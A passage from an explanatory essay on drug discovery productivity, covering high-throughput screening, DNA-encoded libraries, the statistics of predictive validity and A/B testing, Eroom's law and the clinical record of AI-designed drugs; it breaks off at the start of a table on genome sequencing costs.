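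Even this was too slow for the original goal. *Patient-derived stem cells* says that companies wanted to test every plausible compound against every human target, which would take as many as 10^12 assays. A machine running a million assays a day would need more than 2,700 years to do that many, so people still had to decide what to test.

The gains were also uneven. In 1995 Pfizer began to extend automated screening to what the body does to a drug: whether liver enzymes destroy it, how much of it binds to proteins in the blood, and whether it survives in serum. In 1996 the laboratory could run these tests on 90 compounds a week, just over 1% of what its ordinary screens had handled seven years earlier. A machine had to detect each compound individually, so the tests could not rely on a simple flash of light. Pfizer used the tests routinely by 1999, but for some years it could find hits much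 faster than it could learn whether they would survive in a patient.

### What the antibacterial screens produced

*Origin and evolution of high throughput screening* reports that by 1992, screening hits had provided the starting point for about 40% of Pfizer's discovery projects. This figure is for one company, and a discovery project may not produce a drug.

GlaxoSmithKline's antibacterial programme, which produced five leads from 70 screens, is the best-documented disappointment. According to Karen Shaw's workshop account in the National Research Council's *Challenges in Screening* (2014), the company's chemists optimised two of the leads, but none reached human trials.

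Pfizer's record helps to narrow down the cause. GlaxoSmithKline tested mainly isolated enzymes, whereas Vallance notes that Pfizer used a mixture of enzymes and whole bacterial cells. If the enzyme tests had been the main problem, Pfizer should have done better, but it got four leads from 62 screens. The two companies found only nine leads between them, too few to rule out a fairly large difference. Still, the results suggest a problem the companies shared, which Shaw attributes to the compounds they tested. Big companies had largely built their collections to satisfy Lipinski's rules, which most antibiotics break. The new combinatorial libraries did not help, because their designers usually had other diseases in mind.

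In 2007 David Pompliano of Merck, who had helped write GlaxoSmithKline's account, gave a talk titled *Antibacterial Discovery*, subtitled "It's not about the target".

In Shaw's own work on marine microbes, fast tests narrowed the search but left slow work to do on each remaining sample. Her group screened 22,000 crude samples and fractions, and about 7%, or some 1,500, acted against bacteria. A second test checked whether a sample disrupted one specific process in the cell, and it ruled out 80% of those 1,500 as general poisons. Other quick checks removed half of the rest, leaving around 150. For each of these, someone had to regrow the microbe, isolate the active compound and work out its structure. Very few compounds got through these steps, which Shaw expects always to be the slow ones in this kind of search.

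She also asked people who design screens, "Are you looking for a drug, or are you looking for a hit?" Anyone who wants hits should test compounds on the most vulnerable bacterium available and sort through the many successes later, while anyone who wants a drug should start with the most resistant one and hope for a molecule that needs only slight changes. The same robots can run both screens at the same speed, and a manager who judges the department by its hits will probably get the screen designed to produce them.

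### Where the new kinds of drug came from

Antibiotics may be unusually difficult, so the record for drugs in general is also relevant. Between 1999 and 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration approved 259 new agents. Of these, 75 were first in class, meaning they worked through a mechanism no earlier drug had used, and 50 of those 75 were small molecules.

These small molecules came mainly from two kinds of search. In *target-based* screening, researchers choose a protein and look for compounds that act on it. In *phenotypic* screening, they expose cells or animals to compounds and look for a useful effect, without needing to know which protein is responsible. High-throughput screening developed mostly around target-based screening.

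| | Phenotypic | Target-based |
|---|---|---|
| First-in-class small molecules | 28 | 17 |
| Follower drugs | 30 | 83 |

Target-based methods produced far more drugs overall, but most of those drugs worked in the same way as an earlier drug. In the table, 17% of the drugs from target-based methods were first in class, compared with 48% of those from phenotypic screens.

Critics of the industry have put a lot of weight on these numbers, which have two weaknesses. First, they include successes but not attempts. The industry focused mainly on targets in this period, so phenotypic screening probably had fewer attempts behind its 28 drugs, and its true advantage may have been larger. Second, the long delay between starting work on a drug and getting it approved favors phenotypic screening. If a drug takes 12 to 15 years, those approved between 1999 and 2008 were started between about 1984 and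 1996, when phenotypic methods had been around for decades and industrial target-based screening was young. These figures alone don't show which effect is bigger.

The pattern also varies by disease. For the brain and nervous system, phenotypic screening produced seven first-in-class drugs and target-based screening produced one. For infections, the counts were seven and three. For cancer, target-based screening produced more, with five drugs to three. A plausible reason is that biologists had identified proteins that drive particular cancers, so a test on the protein was a reasonable stand-in for the disease. They had not identified comparable proteins for depression or schizophrenia.

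The record is better evidence about what companies chose to measure than about how fast they measured it, and it doesn't show that fast screening is worse than slow screening. Robots can run phenotypic tests too, and chemists found an important group of hepatitis C drugs by screening compounds against the replicating virus in cells.

### The case for the defence

People who run screens are irritated at being blamed for the industry's decline, and they can reasonably reply that sitagliptin for diabetes, maraviroc for HIV and eltrombopag for low platelet counts all began as screening hits. Sorafenib, combinatorial chemistry's best-known success, also began as one, so the two technologies share the credit for it.

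*High-throughput screening of nanoparticles in drug delivery* reports that, of 58 drugs approved between 1991 and 2008 whose original lead is known, 19 (about a third) came from high-throughput screening. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that screening failed. But the sample leaves out every drug whose lead is unknown and every screen that led nowhere. It also cannot show how many of the 19 drugs would have been found by older methods, perhaps a few years later. The same source gives screening a success rate of about 50%, but any such average depends heavily on which diseases are included and what counts as success.

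McGee, an editor at a trade magazine, reported the defenders' other argument, that investments made over the previous decade and a half were only then maturing. By Hughes and colleagues' timetable, the screening machines of 1999 should have started to yield medicines between 2011 and 2014.

Approvals did recover at about that time. Newman and Cragg count 40 to 45 new small molecules worldwide in most years from 1989 to 2000, 18 to 26 in most years of the following decade, and 46 in 2018. The timing fits the defence, but the level weakens it, because a thousandfold increase in testing and a comparable increase in compounds had only returned small-molecule approvals to roughly where they stood when most new drugs came from research that predated the robots. Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, offers a different explanation for the recovery,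 which is that genetics made it easier to match drugs to small groups of patients with the same underlying fault.

Screening appears to have become a useful, ordinary source of leads, but the claim that it would multiply the number of new medicines has not held up well. Some practitioners never made that claim. David Burns, who managed screening at Abbott Laboratories, told McGee that it was "not the panacea". Companies nonetheless kept enlarging their collections. Dunlap, in *Critics of high-throughput screening ask*, describes libraries of more than a million compounds growing by 20% a year, which doubles a library in under four years, and asks whether larger libraries are the way to find more useful compounds.

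### A barcode for every molecule

Split-and-pool synthesis came back in the mid-2010s. The old problem had been finding out which molecule in a mixture was active. Sydney Brenner and Richard Lerner had proposed solving this in 1992 by labeling each molecule with DNA, and the method became practical on a large scale once DNA sequencing was cheap.

The synthesis runs as before, except that each time chemists attach a building block, they also attach a short piece of DNA that identifies it. After three rounds, every molecule carries a barcode that records how they made it. They then test the whole library together, without separate wells, by mixing it with the target protein, washing away everything that does not stick, and copying and sequencing the DNA on what remains. *New strategies to enhance the efficiency and precision of drug discovery* reports that the selection takes a few days and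 tens of micrograms of protein.

*Novel Nucleic Acid Binding Small Molecules Discovered Using DNA-Encoded Chemistry* describes a library of 217.6 million compounds, made using 1,024 building blocks in the first round, 85 in the second and 2,500 in the third. This required 3,609 couplings, or one for about every 60,000 compounds.

Furka quotes an estimate that a conventional collection of a million compounds costs $400 million to $2 billion to create and screen, or roughly $1,100 per compound. A DNA-encoded library of 800 million compounds costs about $150,000, or $0.0002 per compound, but that figure covers only materials, so the true gap is smaller than the roughly five-million-fold difference these figures imply. A conventional collection also holds enough of each compound for many different tests. In one DNA-encoded screen of 4 billion compounds, the whole library came to 5 nanomoles,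 or under a million molecules of each compound. Chemists have to make any promising compound again, without its DNA, before they can do much else with it.

Many useful reactions would damage the DNA barcode, so chemists cannot use them, and the barcode can cover part of the molecule and keep it from binding. Some groups have also gone back to designing their libraries. *Design and synthesis of a chemically diverse, lead-like DNA-encoded library* describes a library of only 3 million members, made from carefully chosen building blocks, and reports a diversity comparable to that of a good conventional screening collection.

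Furka counted nearly 70 published leads from DNA-encoded libraries by 2021, about half of them from the preceding five years. This improves on the first generation, but a lead may not become a drug, as GlaxoSmithKline's five antibacterial leads showed. Du, Li and colleagues (2026) also write in *Unleashing the power of DNA-encoded libraries for challenging targets in drug discovery* that proteins with smooth surfaces, shallow pockets or shifting shapes remain a "formidable challenge".

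Antibiotics will be an interesting test of DNA-encoded libraries. Furka reports leads from parallel screens of 119 proteins from two dangerous bacteria and 42 from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, far more targets than GlaxoSmithKline screened in seven years. The usual DNA-encoded screen, however, shows only whether a molecule binds to a purified protein, not whether it would get inside a bacterium, which is where Lewis thinks the screens of the 1990s failed. One group has injected a library of 194 million compounds into living frog eggs to test binding in conditions closer to the protein's natural surroundings. That experiment improves the test without enlarging the library. If Scannell is right that accuracy generally matters more than testing even hundreds of times as many candidates, this may prove the more valuable kind of progress.

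## Why a more accurate test can beat a hundred times more tests

The antibacterial screens of the 1990s tested far more compounds than earlier searches did, but they measured a proxy that had little to do with curing a patient. A short calculation shows how much running more tests can make up for using an inaccurate test.

### Picking the best of many

Suppose a chemist tests *N* compounds with a cheap proxy and picks the highest scorer. Suppose also that the scores and the true values each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's *predictive validity*, *r*, is the correlation between the scores and the true values. At *r* = 1 the proxy ranks the compounds perfectly, and at *r* = 0 picking the highest scorer is no better than picking at random.

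For a compound that scores *y*,

true value = *r* × *y* + √(1 − *r*²) × *e*

where *e* is an error that averages zero and is unrelated to the score. On average, then, the compound is worth *r* × *y*. At *r* = 0.5, a compound that scores 3 has an expected true value of only 1.5, because high scorers tend to be lucky as well as good. If *m*(*N*) is the highest score to expect from *N* compounds, the winner's expected true value is *r* × *m*(*N*).

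| Compounds tested | Expected top score | True value at *r* = 0.2 | At *r* = 0.5 | At *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

At *r* = 0.5, testing 10,000 compounds instead of 100 raises the winner's expected value from 1.25 to 1.93. The chemist could get the same 1.93 from the original 100 compounds by raising *r* to 0.77.

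Extra tests add little because very high scores are rare in a normal distribution. One compound in 100 scores above 2.32, one in 1,000 above 3.09 and one in a million above 4.75. Doubling the top score expected from 100 compounds would take about two million compounds, whereas doubling *r* doubles the winner's expected value without testing any more compounds.

A good proxy also makes throughput more valuable. Going from 100 compounds to a million adds 0.5 to the winner's value at *r* = 0.2, but 1.9 at *r* = 0.8. Real screens may do worse than the formula, which assumes the proxy works equally well at every score, because compounds that interfere with the assay tend to collect among the top scores.

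### When only rare candidates are any use

Averages can mislead in drug research because a compound that is nearly good enough still fails. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, therefore use two thresholds. A candidate passes the test if its score exceeds the first, and it is truly good if its real value exceeds the second. They judge a test by its positive predictive value, the share of passing candidates that are truly good. The more candidates a laboratory tests for each one it takes forward, the higher it can set the first threshold. If it tests 1,000 for each one, it can require a score of 3.09.

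They ran the model with one good candidate in 100, and again with one in 100,000. Over much of the range, raising *r* by 0.1 improved the positive predictive value more than testing ten times as many candidates, and in some parts of the range it could offset a hundredfold difference in the number tested. When *r* was very low, increasing throughput by several powers of ten made almost no difference.

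*Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a 2022 follow-up by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, gives an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good and a laboratory tests 10,000 candidates for each one it advances. Raising *r* from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the share of good candidates among those advanced, from 5% to 10%. Reaching 10% without raising *r* would take about 40 times as many tests. In the paper's financial model of a large drug company, a gain of 0.1 in *r* is worth nearly as much as doubling the profit on every drug launched.

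Even an excellent test still needs a large enough pool of candidates. Scannell and colleagues estimate that if one candidate in 1,000 is good and *r* is 0.95, the top-scoring candidate out of 200 has only about a 20% chance of working, because most groups of 200 contain no good candidate. The top-scoring candidate out of 600 has a 45% chance. At *r* = 0.5, even the top-scoring candidate out of 2,500 has less than a 5% chance.

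The comparison also leaves out what each improvement costs. A company can buy robots that test ten times as many compounds, but it can't simply buy an extra 0.1 of predictive validity. Measuring *r* is also hard, because candidates that fail early tests never reach patients, so nobody learns how they would have done. It can take hundreds of candidates to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence. Scannell and Bosley suspect that managers favour throughput partly because they can count it.

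### Mice, replicons and strokes

The follow-up applies the model to antibiotics. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk discovered the first sulfa drug by testing probably no more than several hundred dyes in infected mice as well as bacterial cultures. The drug had no effect on bacteria in culture but protected the mice, because their bodies converted it into its active form. A screen on an isolated enzyme would probably have missed it.

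According to Scannell and colleagues, the best of 200 compounds at *r* = 0.8 is more likely to work than the best of ten million at *r* = 0.2. The simple formula gives the same ranking, with expected values of 2.2 and 1.1. However, the *r* values are illustrative, not measurements of Domagk's mice and the later screens. The compounds also matter, since the screening collections of the mid-1990s were rich in chemicals unlikely to lead to good antibiotics. According to the follow-up, however, Domagk also had a very limited choice of chemicals.

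Hepatitis C is a cleaner example, because a new test came first and the drugs followed. Researchers isolated the virus in 1989 but grew so little of it in cells that they often could not tell newly made viral RNA from the RNA they had put in. A decade later, Lohmann and colleagues created the replicon, a shortened viral genome that cannot build a complete virus but copies itself reliably inside cells. Researchers could add a firefly gene that made the cells light up as the replicon copied itself. The replicon resembled a natural infection less closely than the whole virus would have, but it kept the machinery that the drugs had to block. It was critical to discovering most of the first wave of drugs that attack the virus directly, and chemists used it to improve all of these drugs, which cure the infection quickly.

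Stroke researchers ran many animal tests but found few proven treatments. A 2007 review quoted in the follow-up counted at least 883 candidate drugs with some evidence of benefit in animals. Researchers had tried 97 of them in patients, and the evidence of benefit was unequivocal for only two, aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug tPA.

Some of the mismatches between animal studies and human trials were basic. In published animal studies of the drug tirilazad, researchers typically gave it 10 minutes after the stroke, while patients in the failed trials typically got it after 5 hours. White matter, the brain's wiring, makes up less than 10% of a rat's brain and about half of a human's. Yet well-conducted mouse studies of tPA found that it worked when given within about 3 hours, reasonably close to the 4.5-hour window in patients. The same animal can be a good proxy for one treatment and a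 poor one for another, so a laboratory cannot use a single value of *r* for every treatment it tests in that animal.

### Testing the survivors again

Laboratories usually put the survivors of a cheap screen through better tests. Each test multiplies the odds that a surviving candidate is good by

(share of good candidates that pass) / (share of bad candidates that pass)

Suppose one compound in 1,000 is good, and a test passes half of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. Passing the test raises the odds that a compound is good 50-fold, from about 1:1,000 to about 1:20. A second test with the same pass rates and unrelated errors would raise the odds to about 2.5:1, but the two tests together would reject three-quarters of the good compounds.

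Adding tests helps much less when their errors are related. Scannell and Bosley modelled a series of tests that each pass the top tenth of candidates, and counted a candidate as good if its true value was in the top tenth. A single test with *r* = 0.9 found one good candidate for every 14 screened. Two tests in a row at 0.7 found one for every 33, and three at 0.6 found one for every 70. The single test also let through a smaller share of bad candidates.

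A second test can even make the selection worse. Suppose the first test correlates 0.5 with the truth, and the second correlates 0.9 with the first but only 0.3 with the truth. Among compounds with the same first score, those that do better on the second test are worse on average, because their higher second scores mostly reflect errors the two tests share. A company that validates a new assay by checking that it agrees with the old one could easily adopt a test like this.

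Two tests can be more useful together if they make different errors. If each has *r* = 0.5 and their errors are unrelated, their average has *r* = 0.63. For a laboratory with 10,000 compounds, averaging the two tests helps as much as running one test on a million compounds, but only doubles the number of tests. If the two tests correlate with each other at 0.9, their average reaches only 0.51.

### When a few winners are enormous

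This arithmetic assumes that true values follow something like a normal distribution, in which the best of a million candidates is only about twice as good as the best of 100. In some fields, the distribution has *fat tails*, meaning that a few ideas are worth far more than all the rest. In the standard version, the chance that an idea's value exceeds *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. The value of the best of *N* ideas then grows roughly as *N*^(1/α). At α = 2, the best idea is ten times as good when there are a hundred times as many ideas.

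*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) works out what this means for companies that run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. Because a company has a limited number of users, it must choose between a few big tests and many small ones. With a very fat tail, many small tests are better, because even a noisy test will detect a huge success.

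The preliminary version, *A/B Testing* (2018), puts the dividing line at α = 3 and gives a simple argument for it. A test on *n* users has a random error proportional to 1/√*n*, so the smallest effect it can reliably detect is also proportional to 1/√*n*. The total value of all effects larger than that is proportional to *n*^((α − 1)/2). At α = 3 the exponent is 1, so splitting a test in two makes no difference. At α = 2, a half-sized test keeps 71% of the value, so two of them on different ideas yield 1.4 times as much as one big test. At α = 5, a half-sized test keeps a quarter of the value, so splitting the test loses half.

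Azevedo and colleagues then estimated α from about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine, averaging 19 million users each. For the main measure, the proportion of searches in which users found what they wanted, α was about 1.15. They calculated that running 20% more tests, each correspondingly smaller, would increase the total gain by 18.5%. Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes a later version of the research as finding that the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's historical gains.

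*Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a new way to display advertising headlines that a Bing employee suggested in 2012. It needed only a few days of an engineer's time, but managers gave it a low priority and it nearly went untested. When an engineer finally tested it, revenue rose by 12%, according to MarTech Series. The managers' opinion was also a proxy, and apparently a poor one. Azevedo and colleagues suggest that Bing could get its 20% more tests just by no longer screening ideas beforehand.

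Bing's results do not carry over to drug screens, even if the value of drugs has a fat tail. An A/B test measures the chosen outcome on real users, and its error is mostly random noise that rarely produces an enormous value. In a drug screen, the errors can be as extreme as the successes. If the errors have the fatter tail, the top scorer is probably an artefact, and a larger library will mainly produce higher-scoring artefacts. Azevedo and his co-authors worried that a few faulty experiments could look just like a fat tail in their own data, so they removed any experiment that showed signs of a technical problem.

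Bing's engineers care more about two long-run measures of how much people use the search engine than about the short-run proxy. For those measures α was about 4, which is above the dividing line and so favours fewer, bigger tests. The long-run estimates are imprecise because hardly any change moves those measures detectably. Still, the rare huge wins may be mainly on the short-run proxy. The 2018 paper also warns against applying its results to newer products or completely different fields.

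Smaller tests can be worthwhile even without fat tails. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) fitted normal distributions to past results at Netflix and still concluded that the company should run many more, smaller tests if tests cost nothing. With a normal distribution, the value found per user peaks at a certain test size, and Netflix's tests were much larger than that. The paper adds that the answer becomes less clear once tests have costs.

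### Using the results to improve the test

Running many tests also teaches a company how far to trust each one. If true effects are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, and a test has standard error *s*, the best estimate of an idea's effect is

measured effect × τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

When τ and *s* are equal, the company should halve the measured effect. If the distribution of true effects has fat tails, it should cut small measured effects heavily and leave the largest almost alone. The company cannot estimate τ from one experiment, but it can from a large collection. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) is a practical guide to such corrections.

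If every test is equally precise, this correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so it does not raise *r*. It helps a company to decide which changes to adopt and to compare results from tests of different sizes. To find out how well a proxy predicts the real outcome, researchers need some candidates whose real outcome they already know. Scannell and colleagues recommend checking how well a laboratory test ranks drugs whose effects in patients are already known. This works best for diseases that already have many drugs, where the need for a better test is usually smaller.

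### When more tests pay

High throughput is most valuable when the proxy is accurate, a few candidates are worth far more than the rest, and winners are easy to confirm. Easy confirmation matters because a large search always produces some false winners. A website can check a promising change by showing it to more users for another week or two. Boisseranc, Furuseth and colleagues ran large tests to follow up on an earlier study of whether rounded shapes attract more clicks, and their results suggest little or no effect.

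In the follow-up's financial model, getting one drug candidate to its first human trial costs roughly $100 million, including failures along the way. If one in ten of the candidates that reach trials works, a company spends about $1 billion per success before human trials start. A slower test that doubles the success rate could therefore save about $500 million per successful drug.

Some newer antibacterial screens may be both fast and accurate. They test compounds on live bacteria, which rules out any that cannot get inside the cell, and they show early how a compound works. According to Scannell and colleagues, laboratories can now do much of this work at very high throughput.

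## Why new drugs per research dollar fell while the tools improved

Screening was one of many drug-research tools that became far cheaper in the second half of the twentieth century. Scannell also lists DNA sequencing, computational chemistry and X-ray crystallography, which reveals the shapes of proteins. Over the same years, the number of new drugs per research dollar kept falling. Scannell and co-authors named this trend Eroom's law in 2012, reversing the name of Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

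The law describes the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves in a year per billion inflation-adjusted dollars that drug and biotechnology companies spend on research and development. The count includes both small molecules and biological drugs such as antibodies. Halving every nine years from 1950 to 2010 makes 6.7 halvings, or a hundredfold fall. The 2012 paper put the fall at about 80-fold, which corresponds to a halving every 9.5 years.

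The FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs in most years until about 2010, so the decline came from real spending, which must have grown roughly a hundredfold, or about 8% a year. The decade-long delay between much of this spending and the resulting approvals cannot explain the decline. With growth that steady, dividing each year's approvals by spending ten years earlier would raise the ratio by about the same proportion every year and leave its rate of decline unchanged.

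### Four causes

The 2012 paper blamed four things, and Scannell went back over them with Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*.

The first is competition from old drugs. When a patent expires, generic copies often end up selling for about 10% of the branded price, and the drug works as well as ever. The paper called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because songwriters would struggle too if every new song had to beat the Beatles and the old records were free. Generics filled about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and fill more than 90% now. Companies have therefore moved from well-treated diseases to ones like advanced Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed.

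Regulators also became more cautious. Congress tightened the rules for drug approval in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster, and regulators added requirements after each later scandal but rarely removed them. Scannell now thinks the label "cautious regulator" is a little unfair, since regulators reflect what society expects. Doctors in the 1950s treated many patients as "experimental material", which may have been very productive but would horrify people today.

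The paper called the third cause the "throw money at it" tendency. Drug research earned excellent returns from at least the 1960s until about 2000, so companies responded to problems by adding people and budget. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending. Now its research spending exceeds its profits.

The last cause, and the only one that concerns cheap execution, is that companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve the odds that a molecule proves safe and effective in people. Those odds stayed flat for fifty years.

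Generics would have accumulated, and regulators would have asked for bigger trials, regardless of the price of robots. Cheap tools gave managers something to spend money on, but the profits that paid for them came from elsewhere. The tools also arrived too late to explain all of the fall. At one halving every nine years, new drugs per research dollar had already dropped about 22-fold by 1990, when combinatorial chemistry and industrial screening were only getting started. Scannell cites a 1980 article in *Nature* about what was slowing drug innovation.

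The tools may still have done some harm later on. In the 1960s James Black developed beta blockers, which treat angina, by testing compounds on what Scannell recalls as a piece of beating guinea-pig heart. In the early 1970s Black and colleagues refined some of their stomach-acid drugs by testing them in live animals, so a single experiment measured a drug's strength, its side effects and how the body handled it. Each round was slow and covered very few compounds, but it was "remarkably informative". By the 1990s companies usually preferred target-based screens and selected first for tight binding, because this was quick and easy to scale. Some of the compounds they made had other faults too serious for chemists to fix.

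Companies also had a financial reason to prefer cheap chemistry to better experiments. A patent protects a new molecule, but rivals soon benefit from a better laboratory model of a disease, because once an early trial shows that a mechanism works, they can pursue it without having paid for the model. This history is plausible and comes from someone who knows the industry well, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much of the fall after 1990 it explains.

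### How much free discovery could save

Human trials come in three phases. Phase I checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, Phase II looks for a benefit in up to several hundred patients, and Phase III usually involves 300 to 3,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* quotes the FDA's rough pass rates as 70%, 33% and 25–30%. At those rates, about 70 of every 100 drugs that enter trials reach Phase II, 23 reach Phase III and six or seven pass Phase III, but the company pays for the trials of all 100.

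Deloitte, which follows the 20 largest drug companies, puts the average cost of a drug from discovery to launch at $2.67 billion in 2025. The financial model by Scannell and colleagues implies about $1 billion of spending before human trials for each success. These figures come from different methods, but together they suggest that work before trials accounts for about 37% of the cost. If AI made all of that work free, a drug would cost $1.67 billion and each dollar would buy 1.6 times as many drugs. That would reverse about six years of the decline described by Eroom's law.

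The gain is larger if trials cost less than this. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate of $671 million for taking a cancer drug through all three phases, including failures and the cost of capital. If discovery costs $1 billion before trials, making it free would let the same budget produce 2.5 times as many drugs, undoing about 12 years of decline. It would save proportionally less time, because the same estimate puts the length of the trials at 10.8 years. If the whole process takes 12 to 15 years, instant discovery would shorten it by one to four years.

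Cheap candidates could also reduce the saving, because companies may send weaker ones into trials. In the $2.67 billion example, the entire saving disappears if the success rate in trials falls from 10% to about 6%. Scannell suspects that something similar has happened in American cancer research, where high prices attracted many candidates aimed at a limited set of targets. About 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials by 2018. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares AI drug companies to Ferraris queueing at a one-lane toll booth. The venture capitalist Bruce Booth, whose essay Pearlman discusses, believes in AI for biology but expects an abundance of candidates to make the industry's productivity problem worse.

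Better choices would save money at more stages. Doubling the Phase II pass rate would halve what a company spends per approved drug on all work through the end of Phase II, including discovery.

### The turn after 2010

The ratio stopped falling around 2010. Approvals roughly doubled, and the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) gives an average of about 47 a year from 2016 to 2025, with 46 in 2025. Whether research became more efficient is less clear. Scannell's earlier essay, drawing on a 2020 paper by Ringel and colleagues, describes a modest rise in drugs per dollar, but in the interview with Lubroth, Scannell says the ratio has "bumped around flat". If approvals doubled and the ratio stayed flat, real spending must have doubled.

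At the large companies, the cost per drug is still rising. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* shows that it more than doubled from $1.19 billion in 2010 to its 2025 level, although the sample grew from 12 companies to 20 and some of the rise is inflation. Deloitte names failures in Phase III as the biggest driver, and also blames more complicated trials, difficulty recruiting patients and competition between companies for the same patients. The forecast return on research recovered from 1.2% in 2022 to 7.0% in 2025, but the 2025 figure would have been 2.9% without the GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes.

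If Scannell and Ringel's group are right that genetically matching drugs to patients helped reverse the decline in new drugs per research dollar, then cheap automated execution contributed to the reversal, because such matching depends on cheap DNA sequencing.

Another explanation is that companies moved to rare diseases, where each drug has fewer eligible patients. Half of the 46 drugs approved in 2025 were for rare diseases. The other 23 are about as many as were approved in an ordinary year before 2010, although those earlier totals also included some drugs for rare diseases.

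Regulation may also have eased in some respects. In 2025, 33 of the 46 drugs went through at least one programme that speeds up development or review. One such programme, accelerated approval, lets the FDA approve a drug based on a proxy, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone has shown that patients live longer.

Counting approvals cannot separate these explanations, because the same drug often fits all of them. For example, Hyrnuo treats lung cancers with mutations in the HER2 gene, has rare-disease status, and received accelerated approval in 2025.

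### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI offers a newer test of cheap discovery. Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotech companies and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. Their counts, as given in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, include old drugs that AI matched to new diseases and drugs aimed at targets that AI picked.

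| Stage | AI-discovered drugs that passed | Industry pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 40–65%, or about 70% by the FDA's figure |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 (40%) | Estimates from 29% to about 40% |
| Phase III | Too few to give a rate | 25–30% by the FDA's figure |
| FDA approval | None by November 2026 | |

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference between the first two rows to what each phase tests. Phase I mainly tests whether people tolerate the molecule and how their bodies handle it. Phase II tests the biological idea that acting on the molecule's target helps people with the disease. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules but not much better at choosing their targets.

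The Phase I result is probably more than luck. If the true pass rate were 65%, a group of 24 would produce 21 or more successes only about 1% of the time. But AI may not be the only cause. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who point out that most AI programmes work on established biology and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

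The Phase II sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares the 40% with an industry average of 29%, but at a true rate of 29%, ten drugs would produce four or more successes about a third of the time.

Taken at face value, these rates mean that 35% of AI-discovered drugs would clear both phases. The industry figure would be 16% to 26%, assuming pass rates of 40–65% in Phase I and 40% in Phase II. ProMarket reports that Boston Consulting Group, which did the analysis, considers the net effect positive but modest.

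Several prominent candidates have failed. A Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS never got beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and that Exscientia dropped a programme after a competitor's results suggested the approach did not work well. Those results cast doubt on the mechanism, so a better molecule might not have helped.

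AI's best success in drug discovery so far is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI chose the target and designed the molecule. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a Phase II trial at 21 Chinese sites, in which 71 patients tolerated the drug well and benefited more at higher doses. According to a Chinese news report, *AI制药为何仍不能颠覆药物研发？* (吴, 2026), Insilico announced the start of Phase III in July 2026.

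Zasocitinib is closer to approval, with an FDA decision due in early 2027. Even people who worked on it disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and quotes a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls the clinical impact "disappointingly limited". In Timmerman Report, one of the people who wrote the review contrasts the million or more molecules known to act on some biological target with the few thousand drugs on the market. AI could add enormously to the number of known molecules while barely changing the number of marketed drugs.

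It is early to judge AI's effect, since a drug begun in 2020 on the usual timetable would not arrive until the 2030s. This defence is weaker for companies that promised to shorten the timetable. Deloitte suspects that AI is currently adding to the cost per drug.

### What the trend can show about cheap execution

Eroom's law is strong evidence that making the early steps of drug research hundreds of times cheaper is not enough to produce more drugs per dollar. Companies had decades to benefit from better tools, yet the number of new drugs per research dollar kept falling.

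The hundredfold fall in new drugs per research dollar is weak evidence that the tools were useless. If generics, regulation and harder diseases would have cut drugs per dollar 250-fold on their own, and cheaper tools made research 2.5 times more productive, the result would be the same hundredfold fall. It would also be the same if the other causes had produced a 50-fold fall and misplaced faith in screening had doubled it.

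Comparing diseases helps a little, because companies use many of the same tools on all of them. Drugs for rare diseases account for much of the recent growth in approvals. New drugs for rare genetic diseases often have few older drugs to compete with, and researchers can often reproduce the cause of the disease in the laboratory. But their developers also tend to get faster reviews and can often charge very high prices, so several things differ at once in this comparison too.

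## Reading genomes cheaply and what association studies found

Prices fell far more in genetics than in drug screening, where robots had lowered them in the 1990s. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked what its sequencing centres spent per human-sized genome from 2001 to 2022. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* gives the whole series alongside what the cost would have been if it had halved every two years, as in Moore's law.

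| Date | Cost per genome | Cost under Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
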